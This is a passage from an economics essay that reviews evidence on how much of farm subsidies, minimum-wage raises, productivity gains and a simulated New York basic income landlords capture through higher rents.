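A basic income should act more like the negative income tax, because people receive it whether or not they work. Its effect on wages would probably be smaller than the negative income tax's, since a basic income does not shrink as people earn more, so they have less reason to cut their hours. Suppose a basic income worth 10% of wages leads people to offer 1% less work at the old wage, in line with the lottery studies and experiments that Jones and Marinescu cite. If the elasticities of labor supply and demand are both 0.5, wages would rise by 1%, and workers would gain about 10 cents from employers for each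 dollar of basic income. Employers might pass some of this on to customers, especially in services such as childcare, where wages make up much of the cost.

The Alaskan and OpenResearch results support the direction of this effect, though perhaps not its size. Part-time work rose in Alaska, and Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found a moderate fall in labor supply among OpenResearch recipients. Having another income makes it easier for workers to turn down badly paid jobs, although some people fear that employers would cut pay because they know their workers have that income.

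How a payment reaches people may also affect who captures it. Garriga and Tortarolo (2020) studied transfers that employers paid out on the government's behalf and found that employers kept part of the money by paying lower wages. The effect was larger in small firms and those with weaker unions. Paying a basic income directly into people's bank accounts would deny employers this opportunity.

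## Farm payments and the rent of farmland

Many farm subsidies go to whoever farms a particular piece of land, unlike Alaska's dividend, which is the same wherever in the state people live. The supply of land hardly grows in response to a subsidy, so theory predicts that landowners will end up with nearly all of the money. But studies of American and European farms find that, on average, about a third of each extra dollar goes into rent.

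### Why the payment should reach the landlord

Until 1996, American grain farmers received a subsidy when prices were low, but only if they planted the crop for which their land was registered. The Federal Agriculture Improvement and Reform Act of that year removed the planting condition. *The Unintended Beneficiaries of Farm Subsidies* (Boussios, Castillo and Brewer, 2021) explains that payments became "decoupled" from what the farmer grew. They depended instead on the land's "base acres", a record of the crops grown on it in the past, so a farmer could switch from corn to soybeans and still receive the corn payment.

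Suppose a field earns $150 an acre after the farmer has covered seed, fuel, machinery and her own time. Farmers compete for the field, so the rent is $150. The government then starts paying $20 an acre to whoever farms it. If the rent stayed at $150, a neighbor could offer $160 and still make $10 an acre. The bidding stops at $170, when the landlord gets the whole $20. Ciaian, Baldoni and colleagues (2021), in *The Capitalization of Agricultural Subsidies into Land Prices*, point out that this can happen even if the landlord doesn't know about the payment, because competition between farmers who do know is enough to push up the rent.

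This is the rent subsidy formula with a supply elasticity of zero. But the supply of farmland can change slightly, for example when owners clear woodland or sell to developers. With a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, landlords receive 83% of the subsidy under the formula. In a fuller model that includes crop prices and other inputs, Ciaian and colleagues put the landlords' predicted share at 60 to 100% for supply elasticities of 0.1 or less. At a supply elasticity of 0.3, the share could be less than half as large.

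### The same American farms before and after 1996

Productive land earns both a high rent and a high subsidy, so rents and subsidies would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Policy Matters' *Who Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?* explains that the government based payments on each farm's yields in 1981–85, and that land that was productive then is usually productive now.

Kirwan (2009) dealt with this problem by comparing the same farms, nearly 60,000 of them, in the agricultural censuses of 1992 and 1997. The 1996 reform changed the farms' payments, while their soil stayed much the same, so Kirwan could test whether rents grew more on farms whose payments grew more. The new payments also did not vary with crop prices, so farmers and landlords could predict them more easily when they agreed on a rent.

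Kirwan estimated that landlords took only about a quarter of each extra dollar of farm payments. Hendricks, Janzen and Dhuyvetter (2010), in *The Incidence of Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates*, report the estimate as 25 cents, and Boussios and colleagues report it as 21 cents.

The comparison has weaknesses. Crop prices changed between the two censuses, and they affect both rents and subsidies. Subsidies in 1992 came with planting rules that could cost farmers money, so a subsidy dollar was worth less to them then than in 1997. The census recorded each farm's total cash rent but not its rent per acre, so Kirwan divided the total by all rented acres, including those where the landlord takes a share of the crop instead of cash. Kirwan checked the resulting error and judged it small, but Hendricks and colleagues note that the check used data from a single year.

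Their own study followed Kansas farms from 1990 to 2008, about 1,400 in a typical year. Many leases there fix the rent for several years, so their model lets each year's rent depend partly on the previous year's. An extra dollar of subsidy raised rents by 12 cents in the short run and 37 cents in the long run. In a model of this kind, those two figures imply that rents close about a third of the remaining gap to their long-run level each year. The landlord would get 12 cents of each extra dollar in the first year, 20 in the second, 26 in the third and 32 in the fifth.

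Most farmers both own and rent land, and a farm's average subsidy may differ from the subsidy on the fields it rents. Kirwan and Roberts (2016), in *Who Really Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?*, therefore used data on individual fields, from questions they had added to a national survey in 2006 and 2007. Their earlier results, published in Policy Matters, show how much the estimate depends on using field data rather than farm averages. The table gives the estimated rise in rent, in cents, per extra dollar of subsidy on the same farms.

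| Crop | Farm's average rent and subsidy | Field's rent, farm's average subsidy | Field's own rent and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 84 | 51 | 14 |
| Rice | 51 | 17 | 14 |
| Cotton | 38 | 17 | 25 |

In the published version, the field-level estimates are somewhat higher, roughly 20 to 28 cents. The table also gives reason to doubt high estimates from other studies that compare different farms at one time. For example, Goodwin, Mishra and Ortalo-Magné (2010) used farm averages from the same survey and found that rents rose by 50 cents to $1.64 per subsidy dollar, depending on the program and type of lease.

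### A payment that depends on the county

A 2014 law gave economists another way to separate the effect of payments from that of land quality. It replaced guaranteed payments with ones made only after a bad year, and most Midwestern farmers chose a version based on revenue across their county. If the county's revenue per acre from a crop falls below 86% of a benchmark based on recent years, farmers receive the shortfall, up to 10% of the benchmark, on 85% of their base acres.

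With a benchmark of $600, farmers get nothing if county revenue is $516 or more. Revenue of $486 is $30 below that threshold, and the payment is $25.50 per base acre. If revenue is $456 or less, they get the maximum of $51 per base acre. One farmer has almost no influence on the county's revenue, so her payment does not depend on how good her own land is.

Boussios and colleagues compared rents in counties with different revenues. Rents should normally change smoothly with revenue, but if landlords capture part of the payments, a graph of rent against revenue should bend where payments begin and again where they reach the maximum. They estimated from the size of the bends among Midwestern farms in 2015–17 that landlords get 45 to 65 cents of each dollar paid, about twice Kirwan's figure.

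However, the bends appeared at about 85% and 101% of the benchmark, rather than at the 76% and 86% implied by the program's rules. Boussios and colleagues attribute this to averaging across crops, since a county can trigger payments for soybeans in a year when its corn does well. They let the data determine where the bends were, which makes it more likely that a bend would appear by chance. Their estimate was 38 cents after adjusting for differences between farms, and reached 45 only when they allowed for land outside the program. But farmers and landlords also agree on rents before they know the year's revenue, and the resulting error should make the estimate too low. The bottom of the range is fairly close to the long-run figure for Kansas.

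If landlords capture 45 to 65 cents of each subsidy dollar on rented land, their share of the whole program is smaller, because many farmers own their land. Tenants farm about 60% of US cropland, so Boussios and colleagues estimate that landlords gained $1.6 to $2.3 billion a year, or 27 to 39% of about $6 billion in subsidies.

### Europe's payments per hectare

The European Union decoupled most of its farm payments in a reform agreed in 2003. In most of the older member states, farmers received "entitlements", each of which paid out only if its holder also had a hectare of eligible land. Ciaian and colleagues explain that the capture share could be anything from zero to 100%. If there are more entitlements than hectares, farmers with unused entitlements bid for land and the payment goes into rents. If there are more hectares than entitlements, an extra hectare without an entitlement brings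 no payment, so the money goes into the price of entitlements, which are the scarce asset.

Landlords should also capture less when farmers receive different amounts. Suppose one farmer would get €300 for a hectare and the only other bidder would get €100. The first farmer only has to outbid the second, so the rent rises by about €100 and the landlord captures a third of the payment. If both would get €300, the rent would rise by €300.

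*The capitalisation of CAP subsidies into land rents and land values* (Baldoni and Ciaian, 2021) tested both ideas with data on regions across the EU from 1989 to 2016. Landlords captured 9 to 46% of decoupled payments in the short run and 11 to 55% in the long run. They captured more where every farm got the same rate than where rates differed between farms, and this accounts for nearly all of the variation. The scarcity of entitlements made no measurable difference.

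Studies of single countries or groups of countries disagree more. *The Capitalisation of Area Payments into Farmland Rents* covers seven countries that joined the EU in 2004 and paid a flat rate per hectare, a system under which theory predicts that landlords capture a large share. Rents rose by only 19 cents for each extra euro of payments, but the data come from 2004 and 2005, when many leases may not yet have adjusted. At the other extreme, *The capitalization of coupled and decoupled CAP payments into land rental rates* finds that Irish landlords captured 67 to 90 cents per euro before payments were decoupled from production.

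The average of a third comes from *The capitalisation of agricultural subsidies into farmland prices* (Baldoni, Kancs and colleagues, 2021), which collected 719 usable estimates from 26 papers. The average share was 33% for rents and 12% for sale prices. Ciaian and colleagues put the rent figure at 42% in American studies and 26% in European ones. These averages give more weight to papers that report many estimates, and they mix weak comparisons with strong ones.

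The ranking of payment types fits the theory better than the size of the estimates does. Decoupled payments raised rents by 37% of their value on average, payments tied to production by 24% and environmental payments by only 2%. Environmental payments usually require farmers to do something costly, so they add little to what a farmer would bid for land. *A meta-analysis of the capitalisation of CAP direct payments* (Varacca, Guastella and colleagues) also finds that decoupling increased capture in Europe, by an amount that depended on how each country paid out the money.

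### Why landlords get less than predicted

Leases that are slow to adjust are part of the explanation, as the Kansas results show, but even in Kansas the long-run share was only 37%. The high Irish estimates fit this explanation, because *The Capitalisation of Coupled and Decoupled CAP Payments into Land Rental Rates*, a version of the same study, notes that most Irish land lettings last about 11 months. But short leases do not guarantee high capture. In Northern Ireland, where rents are also set yearly, Patton and colleagues (2008) found a share of about 40% for the two main livestock payments.

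Custom may also hold rents down. Many farmland deals are between relatives or neighbors, who pay 6 to 43% less than strangers, according to research that Ciaian and colleagues review. A landlord who already charges less than the market rate may not raise the rent when a subsidy arrives.

Competition may be weak as well. Moving machinery between distant fields is expensive, so a landlord may have only one realistic tenant. If no one else wants the field in the earlier example, competing bids won't push the rent up to $170. If landlord and tenant split the extra $20 evenly, the rent rises to $160, and a landlord in a weaker position gets less. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Subsidy Incidence in Agricultural Land Markets* (2011), people negotiated land rents after tenants received a subsidy. Only 21.5% of the subsidy passed to landlords, both among students and among people who worked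 in agriculture. The students had no rural customs to follow, which suggests that bargaining alone can keep the landlord's share low, at least in an experiment.

Doubts about whether payments will last affect sale prices more than rents, because a buyer pays for future years as well as the current one. That could explain why the average share is lower for sale prices than for rents, but part of the gap comes from the choice of interest rate. Ciaian and colleagues converted price effects into yearly shares at 2.4%, a rate at which a permanent payment of $1 a year is worth about $42. A share of 12% therefore means that land prices rise by about $5 for each dollar of yearly subsidy. At an interest rate of 5%, the same permanent payment is worth $20, and a $5 price rise would be a share of about 26%.

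A subsidy can also raise rents by more than its own amount. Farmers who cannot borrow enough may use it to buy fertilizer or equipment that makes their land more productive, and then bid more to rent land.

### Later owners and the transitional gains trap

If a quarter of a permanent payment of $20 an acre a year goes into the rent, the owner of 100 acres receives an extra $500 a year, and at an interest rate of 5% the land is worth $10,000 more. As with the city flat earlier, whoever owns the land when the payment is announced gets that gain, and a later buyer pays a higher price. *The Buck Stops Where?* finds that subsidies have a large effect on American land values, and notes that the benefits stay with former owners, who may be leaving farming.

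If the government then ended the payment, the later buyer would lose the $10,000, so she has a strong reason to defend a subsidy that has never made her better off. The economist Gordon Tullock named this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). He argued that many government programs bring gains only when they start, and that afterwards people in the industry do no better than normal but would lose heavily if the program ended.

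Tullock assumes that asset prices absorb the whole gain. If rents rise by only a quarter of a $20-an-acre farm payment, tenants keep the other $15 each year, which gives them a reason to want the payment to continue.

New Zealand's government began abolishing most farm subsidies in 1984. Farmland prices fell over the next few years, as Tullock would have expected, and the fall hurt farmers who had borrowed to buy land at the old prices most. But interest rates were very high at the time, which also lowers land prices, so the size of the fall is not a reliable measure of how much of the subsidies landowners had captured. The reform does show that governments can sometimes end a subsidy despite such losses.

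### Cash without an acre attached

A farmer who gives up an acre loses the payment that comes with it, whereas a tenant keeps her whole basic income even if she gives up a spare room. With fixed supply and strong competition, landlords would therefore capture all of a payment per acre, but only 30% of the cash payment in the earlier worked example.

That 30% is close to the 33% measured for farm payments, but for different reasons. The farm figure is low because of slow-adjusting leases, custom and weak competition, while the cash figure is based on the assumption that rents adjust fully in a competitive market. It would be a mistake to reduce the cash estimate in proportion to the shortfall in farm rents, because tenants in a large city mostly rent from strangers and compete with many others for each vacant flat.

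A basic income that pays only local residents, like Alaska's dividend, is somewhere between the two, because people need a home in the area to receive it but get no more money for renting a larger one.

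## Higher local earnings and rents: minimum wages, productive cities and San Francisco

A pay rise, like a basic income, is not tied to housing or land. When many people in one place get a pay rise at the same time, the change in rents shows roughly how much of any extra cash landlords would take.

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George argued that landowners are the first to gain from progress. As a town's workers produce more, people bid more to live and work there, until higher rents have absorbed the gain. George therefore wanted governments to tax land. If he is right, tenants should have the same amount left after housing costs when local earnings rise, so the capture share should be close to 100%. In a milder version of his argument, landowners take a large part of the gain but not all of it, and they take more where building is difficult.

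### Japan raises its minimum wages

Minimum wages in Japan hardly changed in the years before 2007. A revised law then made it a priority to close the gap between what minimum-wage workers earned and what people on public assistance received. The gap varied across the country's 47 prefectures, so minimum wages rose faster where it was wider.

*Minimum Wages and Housing Rents* (Yamagishi, 2021) compared rents across Japanese prefectures using about 5.7 million advertisements for cheap apartments from 2002 to 2013, adjusting for each apartment's size, age, floor and building material. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised rents by 2.5 to 4.5%. The largest minimum wage increases were mainly in urban prefectures, including those around Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya, where rents might have risen faster anyway. But Yamagishi found no sign that rents there were rising faster before the minimum wage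 reform.

If a tenant spends 30% of her budget on housing, a 2.5% rent increase costs her 0.75% of that budget. If her earnings rose by the full 10%, landlords captured 7.5% of her raise, or 13.5% if rents rose by 4.5%, the top of the range. These shares are probably too low, because some tenants of cheap flats earn more than the minimum wage, and some couples may have only one partner earning it. If tenants' earnings rose by 5% on average, landlords' share would be 15 to 27%.

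Yamagishi also uses rents to judge whether workers gained overall, since some can lose their jobs when the minimum wage rises. If people can move freely, rents rise only where the increase makes workers better off on balance. In the extreme version of this model, as with unlimited migration to Alaska, higher rents cancel the whole net gain. Moving between Japanese prefectures costs money, so workers probably kept some of the gain.

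### American minimum wages and commuters

Many American cities set their own minimum wages, and people who work in a city often live outside it. When Chicago raised its minimum from $12 to $13 in July 2019, some of the extra pay went to workers who lived in the suburbs. Borg and colleagues therefore calculated, for each ZIP code, the average minimum wage in the places where its residents worked. They then compared monthly rents in ZIP codes that had the same local minimum wage but whose residents worked in different places.

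A 10% increase in the minimum wage at people's workplaces raised rents where they lived by 0.69%, with a margin of error from about 0.1 to 1.3%. When the minimum rose by 10% in both places, the estimated rent increase was 0.47%. The increase may have been smaller because local shops and restaurants raised their prices, leaving residents with less to spend on housing, but the evidence that the two estimates differ is weak.

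Borg and colleagues simulated two minimum wage increases to estimate how much of the extra wages landlords would capture. If the federal minimum rose from $7.25 to $9, landlords would get 9.3 cents of each extra dollar of wages across the affected metropolitan areas. If Chicago's rose from $13 to $14, landlords in greater Chicago would get 11.2 cents. Both figures assume that a 10% higher minimum wage raises total wages in an area by 1%. If total wages rose by only 0.6%, landlords would get about 16 and 19 cents, respectively. The simulation also treats every household as a tenant, so it overstates what landlords collect where many workers own their homes.

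These results agree fairly well with the cash formula. In the middle row of the original table, a 1% increase in income raises rents by 0.58%, while Borg and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of 0.47 to 0.69%. If rent takes 30% of income, as in the table, those estimates imply that landlords would capture 14 to 21 cents of each extra dollar, compared with the table's 17.5 cents. The simulated shares are lower mainly because housing takes closer to a fifth of wages in the simulation.

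Landlords' share also depends on where tenants live. In the Chicago simulation, it was 9.2 cents in the typical ZIP code inside the city and 15.8 cents in the typical one outside. Suburban tenants who work locally and get no raise also pay the higher rent.

Borg and colleagues describe their rent estimate as comparable to Yamagishi's, but they quote the Japanese figure at about a tenth of its published size. Rents in Japan responded several times as strongly as rents in the United States. Much of that gap may arise because Yamagishi studied cheap apartments, where minimum-wage workers are likely to live, while the American data cover typical listings in each ZIP code, whose tenants mostly earn more. Rents can therefore respond very differently to the same minimum-wage increase even if landlords capture a similar share of the extra earnings.

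*Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?* (Bowdle, 2025) found a smaller effect. It tracked asking rents in 4,666 American apartment buildings before and after 22 minimum wage increases, comparing buildings within the same metropolitan area. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised rents by 0.31% within two months, and by 0.53% in cheaper buildings, but the effect then faded until it was indistinguishable from zero. Landlords may have brought forward increases they had planned for later in the year. Or rents may have caught up in the comparison buildings, since many of their tenants commute to places where the minimum had risen. In that case the effect lasted, but a comparison within one metropolitan area could no longer detect it.

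At the other extreme, Borg and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Ambrose and Diop in which rents rose by 7.3% after minimum wage increases that averaged about 10%. If total wages rose by 1% and tenants spent 30% of their income on rent, landlords would have gained more than two dollars for every extra dollar of wages, which is hard to believe for tenants in general. Penn State's *Higher minimum wage may reduce rent defaults but raise rent payments* describes a more plausible sequence from Ambrose's research, in which tenants missed fewer payments until landlords raised their rents.

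### When a city's factories become more productive

A minimum wage increase adds little to a city's total income. Productivity growth can add much more, and it attracts workers from elsewhere, so it is a better test of George's prediction. *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth* (Hornbeck and Moretti, 2024) finds that local workers gain from productivity growth even after paying more for housing. The detailed figures here are from the 2019 working paper of the same name, which covers 193 American metropolitan areas.

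Hornbeck and Moretti measured how much more factories produced in 1990 than in 1980 from the same labor, equipment and materials. Rising local wages and rents can themselves affect what factories produce and charge, so simply comparing cities would be misleading. Instead, they predicted each city's productivity growth from its mix of industries in 1980 and the nationwide productivity growth of those industries. If computer makers became more productive everywhere, a city that already had many of them should have gained more. Using patents, exports and share prices to make the predictions changed which cities were expected to gain more, but the results were similar.

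The table shows the estimated effect of a 1% gain in factory productivity between 1980 and 1990.

| Outcome in the same city | Change by 1990 | Change by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +2.38% | +4.16% |
| Average earnings | +0.91% | +1.45% |
| Rents | +0.98% | +1.47% |
| Tenants' purchasing power | +0.36% | +0.62% |
| Purchasing power of homeowners who stay | +0.68% | +1.11% |

By 2000, tenants had lost 57 cents of each extra dollar to higher local prices. With a third of spending going on housing, about 33 cents went to landlords. The other 24 cents or so went to local goods and services such as haircuts and restaurant meals. This second figure is less certain, because Hornbeck and Moretti had little data on those prices and inferred them from rents, using the relationship between the two in 23 cities.

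The strong form of George's prediction fails, since tenants kept 43 cents of each dollar. The milder form fits the evidence much better, because rents rose by as large a percentage as earnings and house prices rose by 2.46%. People who had bought homes before the boom gained almost twice as much purchasing power as tenants if they stayed in the city, and 1.60% if they could sell and move somewhere cheaper.

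Newcomers explain most of the landlords' 33 cents. The number of households rose by about the same percentage as jobs, so the number of homes rose 4.16% while rents rose 1.47%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 2.8. That is far above Baum-Snow and Han's average of 0.3 for the number of homes in an urban neighborhood. Unlike an existing neighborhood, a metropolitan area can spread outward over twenty years. With a supply elasticity of 2.8 and no newcomers, landlords would get only 6 cents per dollar under the cash formula.

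A national basic income would not draw everyone to the same place, so 6 cents is the better long-run guide if builders still respond as they did in the 1980s and 1990s. Glaeser and Gyourko report a slowdown in construction, which suggests that builders no longer do.

### Gains for people who stay and people elsewhere

College graduates moved toward productive cities more readily than other workers. A 1% productivity gain raised the number of graduates working in a city by 5.82% and the number of workers with no more than a high school education by 3.23%. The arriving graduates competed with those already there, which held down graduates' pay. By 1990, earnings had risen by 0.60% for graduates and 1.12% for the less educated workers, and the earnings gap between the top and bottom tenths of workers had narrowed.

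Less educated tenants still gained after paying the higher rents, while the gain for graduate tenants was too small to distinguish from zero. NBER's *Who Gains When a City Has a Productivity Spurt?* (2018) reports that local low-skilled workers who owned their homes gained the most, because they had a larger pay rise and were protected from higher rents.

Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that Houston's productivity growth in the 1980s drew in about 86,000 workers by 2000, including 4,551 from Dallas and 3,218 from Austin (3.1% of Austin's workforce). Employers in the places these workers left had to pay more to fill jobs, and landlords there had fewer potential tenants. Adding up these small effects across all cities, Hornbeck and Moretti estimate that 38% of workers' total gain in purchasing power occurred outside the cities where productivity rose.

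Tenants in those other cities paid lower rents, while homeowners' properties lost some value. Across the country, landowners' gains and losses largely canceled out, and workers received most of the benefit. This result is a serious problem for George's claim about progress as a whole, though it depends on assumptions about where the migrants came from and how strongly employers responded.

Hornbeck and Moretti's calculation is less reassuring about a universal payment because it holds the total number of workers fixed, so every tenant who arrives in Houston means one fewer tenant somewhere else. A basic income would raise tenants' incomes in Houston, Dallas and Austin at the same time. Housing demand could then rise in one city without another losing tenants, and landowners' gains would not be offset by losses elsewhere.

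### Whether building limits decide the result

According to the milder form of George's prediction, the same boom should enrich landowners more in a city where surrounding water or strict building rules make supply less elastic, and most urban economists agree.

In 2010, Albert Saiz estimated housing supply elasticities for American metropolitan areas from their water, steep slopes and building regulations. Hornbeck and Moretti used his estimates to divide their cities into two groups. A 1% productivity gain raised rents by 2.3% where supply was less elastic and by 1.2% where it was more elastic. The difference is in the expected direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Yamagishi cites a 2020 study by Hughes in which American minimum wages raised rents only where housing supply was inelastic.

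Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) tested the standard view in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*. Between 2000 and 2020, house prices, housing and population grew faster in cities where incomes grew faster, and these responses were the same whatever a city's estimated supply elasticity. If estimates like Saiz's captured real differences, prices should have responded more in the constrained cities and housing less. They found the same pattern for rents, for the longer period from 1980 to 2020 and with other measures of elasticity. They conclude that relaxing building rules may do little for affordability.

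The economist Salim Furth objected that a city's total income depends on how much it builds. If two cities become equally attractive and one builds thousands of homes, its population grows and its total income rises sharply, while in the city that builds little, prices rise and population and total income grow slowly. Comparing cities by total income growth would therefore hide the effect of building. Furth also argued that the estimates still showed different rates of price growth in constrained and unconstrained cities, and that the largest cities should be examined separately.

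In their *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues reject the objection about total income and report the same results using income per person. Using income per person only partly answers the objection, because high housing costs can push poorer people out of a city and raise its average income. Their tests based on outside causes of local demand answer it better, because those causes do not depend on how much the city builds.

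In *Frequently Asked Questions About and Comments On Supply Constraints Do Not Explain* (2025), Louie and colleagues say that measured differences in supply between metropolitan areas do not matter, but they do not claim that supply is irrelevant. They treat their statement as equivalent to saying that cities' supply curves look much alike, which it is not if the measures are poor. Baum-Snow and Han's finding that elasticities vary more within metropolitan areas than between them offers some support for the view that cities' supply curves are alike.

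If housing supply does respond similarly everywhere, landlords would capture a similar share of a basic income in San Francisco and Houston. The dispute is about how much that share varies between places, so settling it would not show whether the national average is large or small.

Louie and colleagues suggest that housing quality helps explain their results. Growth may lead people in some cities to want better homes and people in others to want more homes. If so, comparing average house prices between cities would overstate what landowners gain from the same house on the same land.

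### San Francisco's AI boom

Hornbeck and Moretti name San Francisco and New York as cities where rapid productivity growth has raised the cost of living and benefited people who already owned land. San Francisco is now the center of another boom. OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered there, pay their staff partly in shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares. San Francisco rents were then rising faster than those in most large American cities.

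The timing fits the view that AI money raised rents, but the city was also recovering from a slump. Asking rents had fallen by roughly a quarter in the first year of the pandemic, when many office workers left, and would probably have risen as people returned even without an AI boom. Construction absorbed little of the demand from either source, because San Francisco has about 400,000 homes and in most years adds only a few thousand, or around 1%.

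If San Francisco rents are only returning to their pre-pandemic level, landlords are regaining what they lost in the pandemic, and AI pay has little to do with it. Landlords are capturing part of the AI industry's gains if its workers are bidding rents up beyond that level. Rent increases concentrated near AI offices, or in the weeks after large share sales, would point to AI pay, while a general recovery should raise rents more widely.

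Tenants outside the AI industry would bear much of any rent increase caused by AI pay. Suppose all tenants in a city start with the same income and similar flats, and one in ten then gets a 50% pay rise. With an income elasticity of 0.7, that group wants 35% more space, so total demand rises by 3.5%. With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 0.7, rents rise by 2.9%. A teacher paying $2,000 a month would pay about $58 more, with no increase in her salary. If well-paid newcomers also raised the number of tenants by 3%, her rent would go up by another $50.

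Without the newcomers, landlords capture 17.5 cents of each extra dollar, the same as if everyone had received the same percentage raise. But the people who got the raise pay only a tenth of the rent increase on existing flats, and tenants with unchanged incomes pay the rest. In practice, high earners compete mainly for expensive flats, which protects poorer tenants at first. That protection weakens as people outbid for those flats bid for cheaper ones.

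## A basic income for New York City in a model, paid for in five ways

Unlike a boom such as San Francisco's, a basic income usually doesn't bring new money into a city, because somebody has to pay for it, and those who pay have less to spend on housing. *Universal Basic Income and the City* (Esmkhani, Favilukis and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2021) simulates a payment of $5,000 a year to every household in the New York metropolitan area. Average rents fell by 3.0% when residents paid for it through a general income tax, and rose by 1.7% when the money came from outside.

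With about 7.1 million households, the payments would cost roughly $36 billion a year. They come to about $1,900 per person, far less than the $12,000 a year in the OpenResearch trial. The researchers call the paper preliminary and incomplete, and its numbers have moved between drafts. In the 2019 version, according to Phenomenal World, rents fell by 3.8% under a general income tax and by 9.0% under a more progressive one. The 2021 figures are 3.0% and 5.4%. (The paper's text and tables also differ slightly, and the figures here come from the tables.)

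### Two zones and a limit on building

The model divides the area into Manhattan, where all the jobs are, and the other 24 counties. Households choose where to live, how much floor space to take, whether to rent or own, how long to work and how much to save. People who live outside Manhattan spend time and money commuting. Landlords are local households that own more property than they live in, while the owners of the city's firms live elsewhere.

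Each zone has a maximum amount of housing, and building gets more expensive as the zone approaches it. This part comes from an earlier model of New York. *Affordable Housing and City Welfare* (Favilukis, Mabille and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2018) presents that model and sets the housing supply elasticity at 0.76 for the metropolitan area, to match Saiz's estimate, and at 0.015 for Manhattan, which is much closer to its limit.

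The model reproduces many features of the real city. Its median rent is $2,432 a month, compared with $2,390 in the data, and average earnings are about $124,000 in both. But rent takes 29% of tenants' income in the model and 42% in the data, so the model probably understates how much a rent increase would hurt tenants.

### Why rents fall when residents pay

An equal payment to everyone leaves the gaps between incomes unchanged, so *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the source of the money as the key question once the whole economy adjusts. Esmkhani and colleagues kept the payment the same and changed only who paid for it. The table shows the effect on rent per square foot, hours worked and non-housing spending.

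| Source of the money | Average rent | Manhattan rent | Rent elsewhere | Hours worked | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General income tax | −3.0% | −2.3% | −2.6% | −4.4% | −5.0% |
| More progressive income tax | −5.4% | −5.3% | −6.0% | −10.1% | −11.6% |
| Wealth tax | −3.0% | −2.6% | −3.2% | −2.8% | −5.3% |
| Half wealth tax, half corporate tax | −1.0% | −0.4% | −0.3% | −4.1% | −1.3% |
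| Outside money | +1.7% | +2.0% | +2.7% | −5.0% | +2.6% |

The model calculates a household's income after tax from its income before tax, y:

income after tax = λ × y^(1 − τ)

A lower λ means higher taxes for everyone, and a higher τ makes the tax more progressive. The general income tax lowers λ from 0.75 to 0.708, which cuts every household's after-tax income by 5.6%. A household that used to take home $89,000 pays about $5,000 more in tax and breaks even after receiving the basic income. Households with less are net beneficiaries, and those with more are net contributors.

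The basic income itself only moves money around, so it doesn't make the city as a whole poorer. Rents fall because people respond by working and saving less. Low earners need the wages less, and high earners keep less of each extra dollar, so both work fewer hours and average earnings fall by 1.5%. Average wealth eventually falls by 15%, because poorer households now have a secure income to fall back on and richer ones pay more tax on what their savings earn.

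That loss of wealth probably matters more than the lost earnings. In the 2018 model, average wealth is about 5.6 times yearly income and the interest rate is roughly 2.6% a year, so losing 15% of wealth lowers yearly income by about 2%. With less income from both work and savings, households choose homes that are 3.3% smaller, and rents fall.

The more progressive tax falls mainly on high earners, who cut their hours sharply. Average earnings drop by 5.5%, and many high earners leave Manhattan for cheaper homes in the suburbs. Lower-income households replace them and each take up less space. Housing demand falls much further than under the general tax, and rents fall about twice as much.

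A wealth tax doesn't reduce the reward for working, and average earnings rise slightly. But people would rather spend their savings than pay tax on them every year, so wealth falls by 31%. This leaves them with less to live on later in life, and rents therefore fall by about as much as under the general income tax, even though people earn more.

With the mixed tax, half the money comes from firms whose owners live outside the city. The model's firms cannot move away or cut their investment, and the owners' losses do not reduce demand for housing in New York. This half of the money therefore affects landlords almost exactly as outside money would. In both zones, the change in rent is about midway between the changes under the wealth tax and outside money. A corporate tax that covered the whole cost would probably raise rents by about 2% in Manhattan and 2.6% elsewhere.

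When all the money comes from outside, as it did in the Kenyan villages, nobody in the city pays more tax. People use part of the gain to work less, but they still have more to spend, and they want more space. Labor becomes scarcer, so wages rise by 1% and building becomes more expensive. The higher demand and building costs both push up rents.

### From a 1.7% rise to a capture share

A 1.7% increase on a rent of $2,432 a month is about $485 a year, or a tenth of the $5,000 payment. But rents rose by 2.0% in Manhattan and 2.7% elsewhere, which cannot average to 1.7% unless something else also changed.

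The payment changes where people live. Manhattan, where rent per square foot is almost three times as high as in the other counties, has 5.6% fewer households after the payment begins. When a household moves from an expensive place to a cheaper one, the average rent falls even if no landlord has cut a price. Weighting each zone's rent by its number of households before and after the payment reproduces the 1.7% fall.

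The capture share covers only higher prices for the same home, so it should be calculated from the rent increases within each zone. The model's rents work out to roughly $2,240 a month outside Manhattan and $4,070 in Manhattan. Tenants would pay about $735 more a year outside Manhattan and about $980 more in Manhattan. On average, landlords would capture about 15% of the payment.

The simple cash formula gives almost the same answer, a capture share of 16%. It uses the supply elasticity of 0.76 and a demand elasticity of about 0.7. New Yorkers spend 23% of their income on housing, and in the model their demand for it rises roughly in line with their income. The match is partly luck, since the formula ignores the changes in working hours and building costs.

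Phenomenal World calls outside money "a kind of worst case scenario" for inflation and concludes from the small rent increases that fears about housing costs are overblown. But the increases are small mainly because the payment is small. A tenant who loses 15% of her payment to higher rent loses the same share whether the rent rises by 2.7% or 10%.

### Rents at the bottom and at the top

Because of taxes, Widerquist expects upward pressure on housing costs only where net beneficiaries live, and downward pressure where net contributors live. Many people in the middle would come out about even. Taxes on the richest would leave them less money to invest in land, which would make housing cheaper for everyone.

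This is a good answer to the claim that everyone will have $5,000 more to spend on rent. It is less reassuring for poor tenants, who mostly don't rent the kinds of homes net contributors live in. Suppose a household takes home $30,000 and spends $12,000 of it on rent. Under the general income tax it receives $5,000 and pays $1,680, so its income rises by 11%. If it competes only with similar households, and the elasticities are those in the middle row of the first worked example, its rent rises by 6.5%, or $775 a year. Landlords would take 15.5% of the payment, or 23% of what is left of the payment after the new tax.

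A household that takes home $200,000 would pay $11,200 and be $6,200 worse off. If it also competed for housing only with similar households, its rent would fall by nearly 2%. Average rents could stay level or fall while rents on the cheapest flats rose.

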